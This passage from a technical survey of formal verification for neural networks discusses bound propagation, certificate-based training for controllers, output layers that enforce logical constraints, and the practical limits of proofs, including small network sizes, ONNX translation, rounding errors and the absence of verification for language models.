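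Verifiers differ in how much of this they apply to the formula itself. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a tool that appends the output constraints to the network as an extra affine layer, so it bounds the quantities in the formula directly instead of the raw outputs. For "or", it creates a separate branch for each alternative and combines the branches in one matrix. If a verifier requires a single branch to hold throughout the region, it still fails on the example above.

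### Certified training for control

Flinkow and colleagues' posters list certified training as future work, but the 2026 experiments with QLL still relied on attacks. Research on control has gone further with one class of formulas. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) deals with systems that move partly at random, described by stochastic differential equations. It trains a second network V, called a certificate, that assigns a number to each state. If V satisfies a set of inequalities over the whole state space, the probability that the controller succeeds has a proven lower bound.

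The method divides the state space into cells and bounds V on each one. The loss measures how far these bounds allow V to violate the inequalities. A loss of 0 proves that the certificate is valid everywhere, which an attack cannot do. Training needs no sample states or simulated trajectories because the cells cover every state. The paper also proves that for a valid certificate, the loss approaches 0 as the cells shrink, provided the bounds become exact in the limit. A proof can therefore fail simply because the cells are too large, in which case smaller cells can make it succeed.

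The paper presents this as a general framework for hard constraints of the same form, as long as the network is smooth enough. The framework does not cover arbitrary formulas, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The paper offers a sampling method as an alternative, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

### Outputs that satisfy the formula by construction

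A final layer can enforce some requirements, which removes the need to attack each network or prove that it complies. For the dice, the layer could compare the scores within each pair of opposite faces and report the face with the higher score. With scores of 0.9 and 0.2 for faces 1 and 6, 0.8 and 0.1 for faces 2 and 5, and 0.7 and 0.6 for faces 3 and 4, it reports 1, 2 and 3. Every network with this layer meets the "exactly one" requirement on every input, whereas with the best training method the requirement could be proved for only 14.7% of images. The layer can still report the wrong faces, and a slight change to the photograph can still make it report face 4 instead of face 3.

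Flinkow and colleagues list several methods that build constraints into a layer. CCN+ and Semantic Probabilistic Layers do this for logical constraints. The Disjunctive Refinement Layer and the Probabilistic Algebraic Layer extend the idea to non-convex constraints, where a point between two permitted outputs may be forbidden. For example, if a probability p must be at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, a layer can enforce this by moving any value in between to the nearer limit. The Disjunctive Refinement Layer covers quantifier-free linear inequalities over real numbers, so it can handle "or" directly.

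A layer can also use the input to decide when a requirement applies. If the glider is at least 2 metres above its line, the layer can return the larger of the controller's output and 0.187. The layer only has to evaluate the condition at the current position, so it can handle the slanted boundary that a box could not describe. However, the output may jump at that boundary. A controller that returns 0.181 just outside the region would return 0.187 just inside it, which would violate any Lipschitz condition that covers both points.

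Robustness does not fit this approach, because it compares outputs for different inputs. The layer cannot determine which original image its input might be a perturbed version of. Enforcing such requirements means restricting the weights throughout the network. A ReLU network without negative weights is monotone in every input, and bounding a network's Lipschitz constant limits how quickly its output can change as the input changes. These restrictions also rule out many functions that the task might require.

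### Size of the networks and exactness of the proofs

The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards. The MNIST network in the QLL experiments has two convolutional layers, with 4 and 8 channels, followed by two fully connected layers. The drone controller has hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. Flinkow and colleagues chose small networks to keep verification feasible, but it still took 8 days and 19 hours on one machine, more than twice as long as training. They describe their experiments as "purely demonstrative" and not representative of real applications.

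A proof may also concern a slightly different network from the one in use. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers check a version translated into the ONNX format, whose documentation doesn't define every operation precisely. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* notes that Luna's guarantees, like those of other leading tools, ignore rounding errors in the verifier's arithmetic. *TorchLean* addresses mistakes in the verifier by letting an external tool produce the bounds and having Lean recompute them. Lean accepts a bound that is looser than its own and rejects a tighter one unless it can prove that bound. The part of TorchLean that computes bounds entirely within Lean is for demonstration-sized networks.

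None of these experiments trains or verifies a large language model. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues came closest in their work on sentences, where a language model produced the embeddings, but their proofs covered only a small classifier that took 30 numbers as input. A proof about a chatbot's answers would have to include the language model itself, which runs again for every word or word fragment it adds. It would also need a formula for the requirement, and nobody has written "the answer is honest" as an inequality between outputs like "the total probability of these three classes exceeds that of those six".
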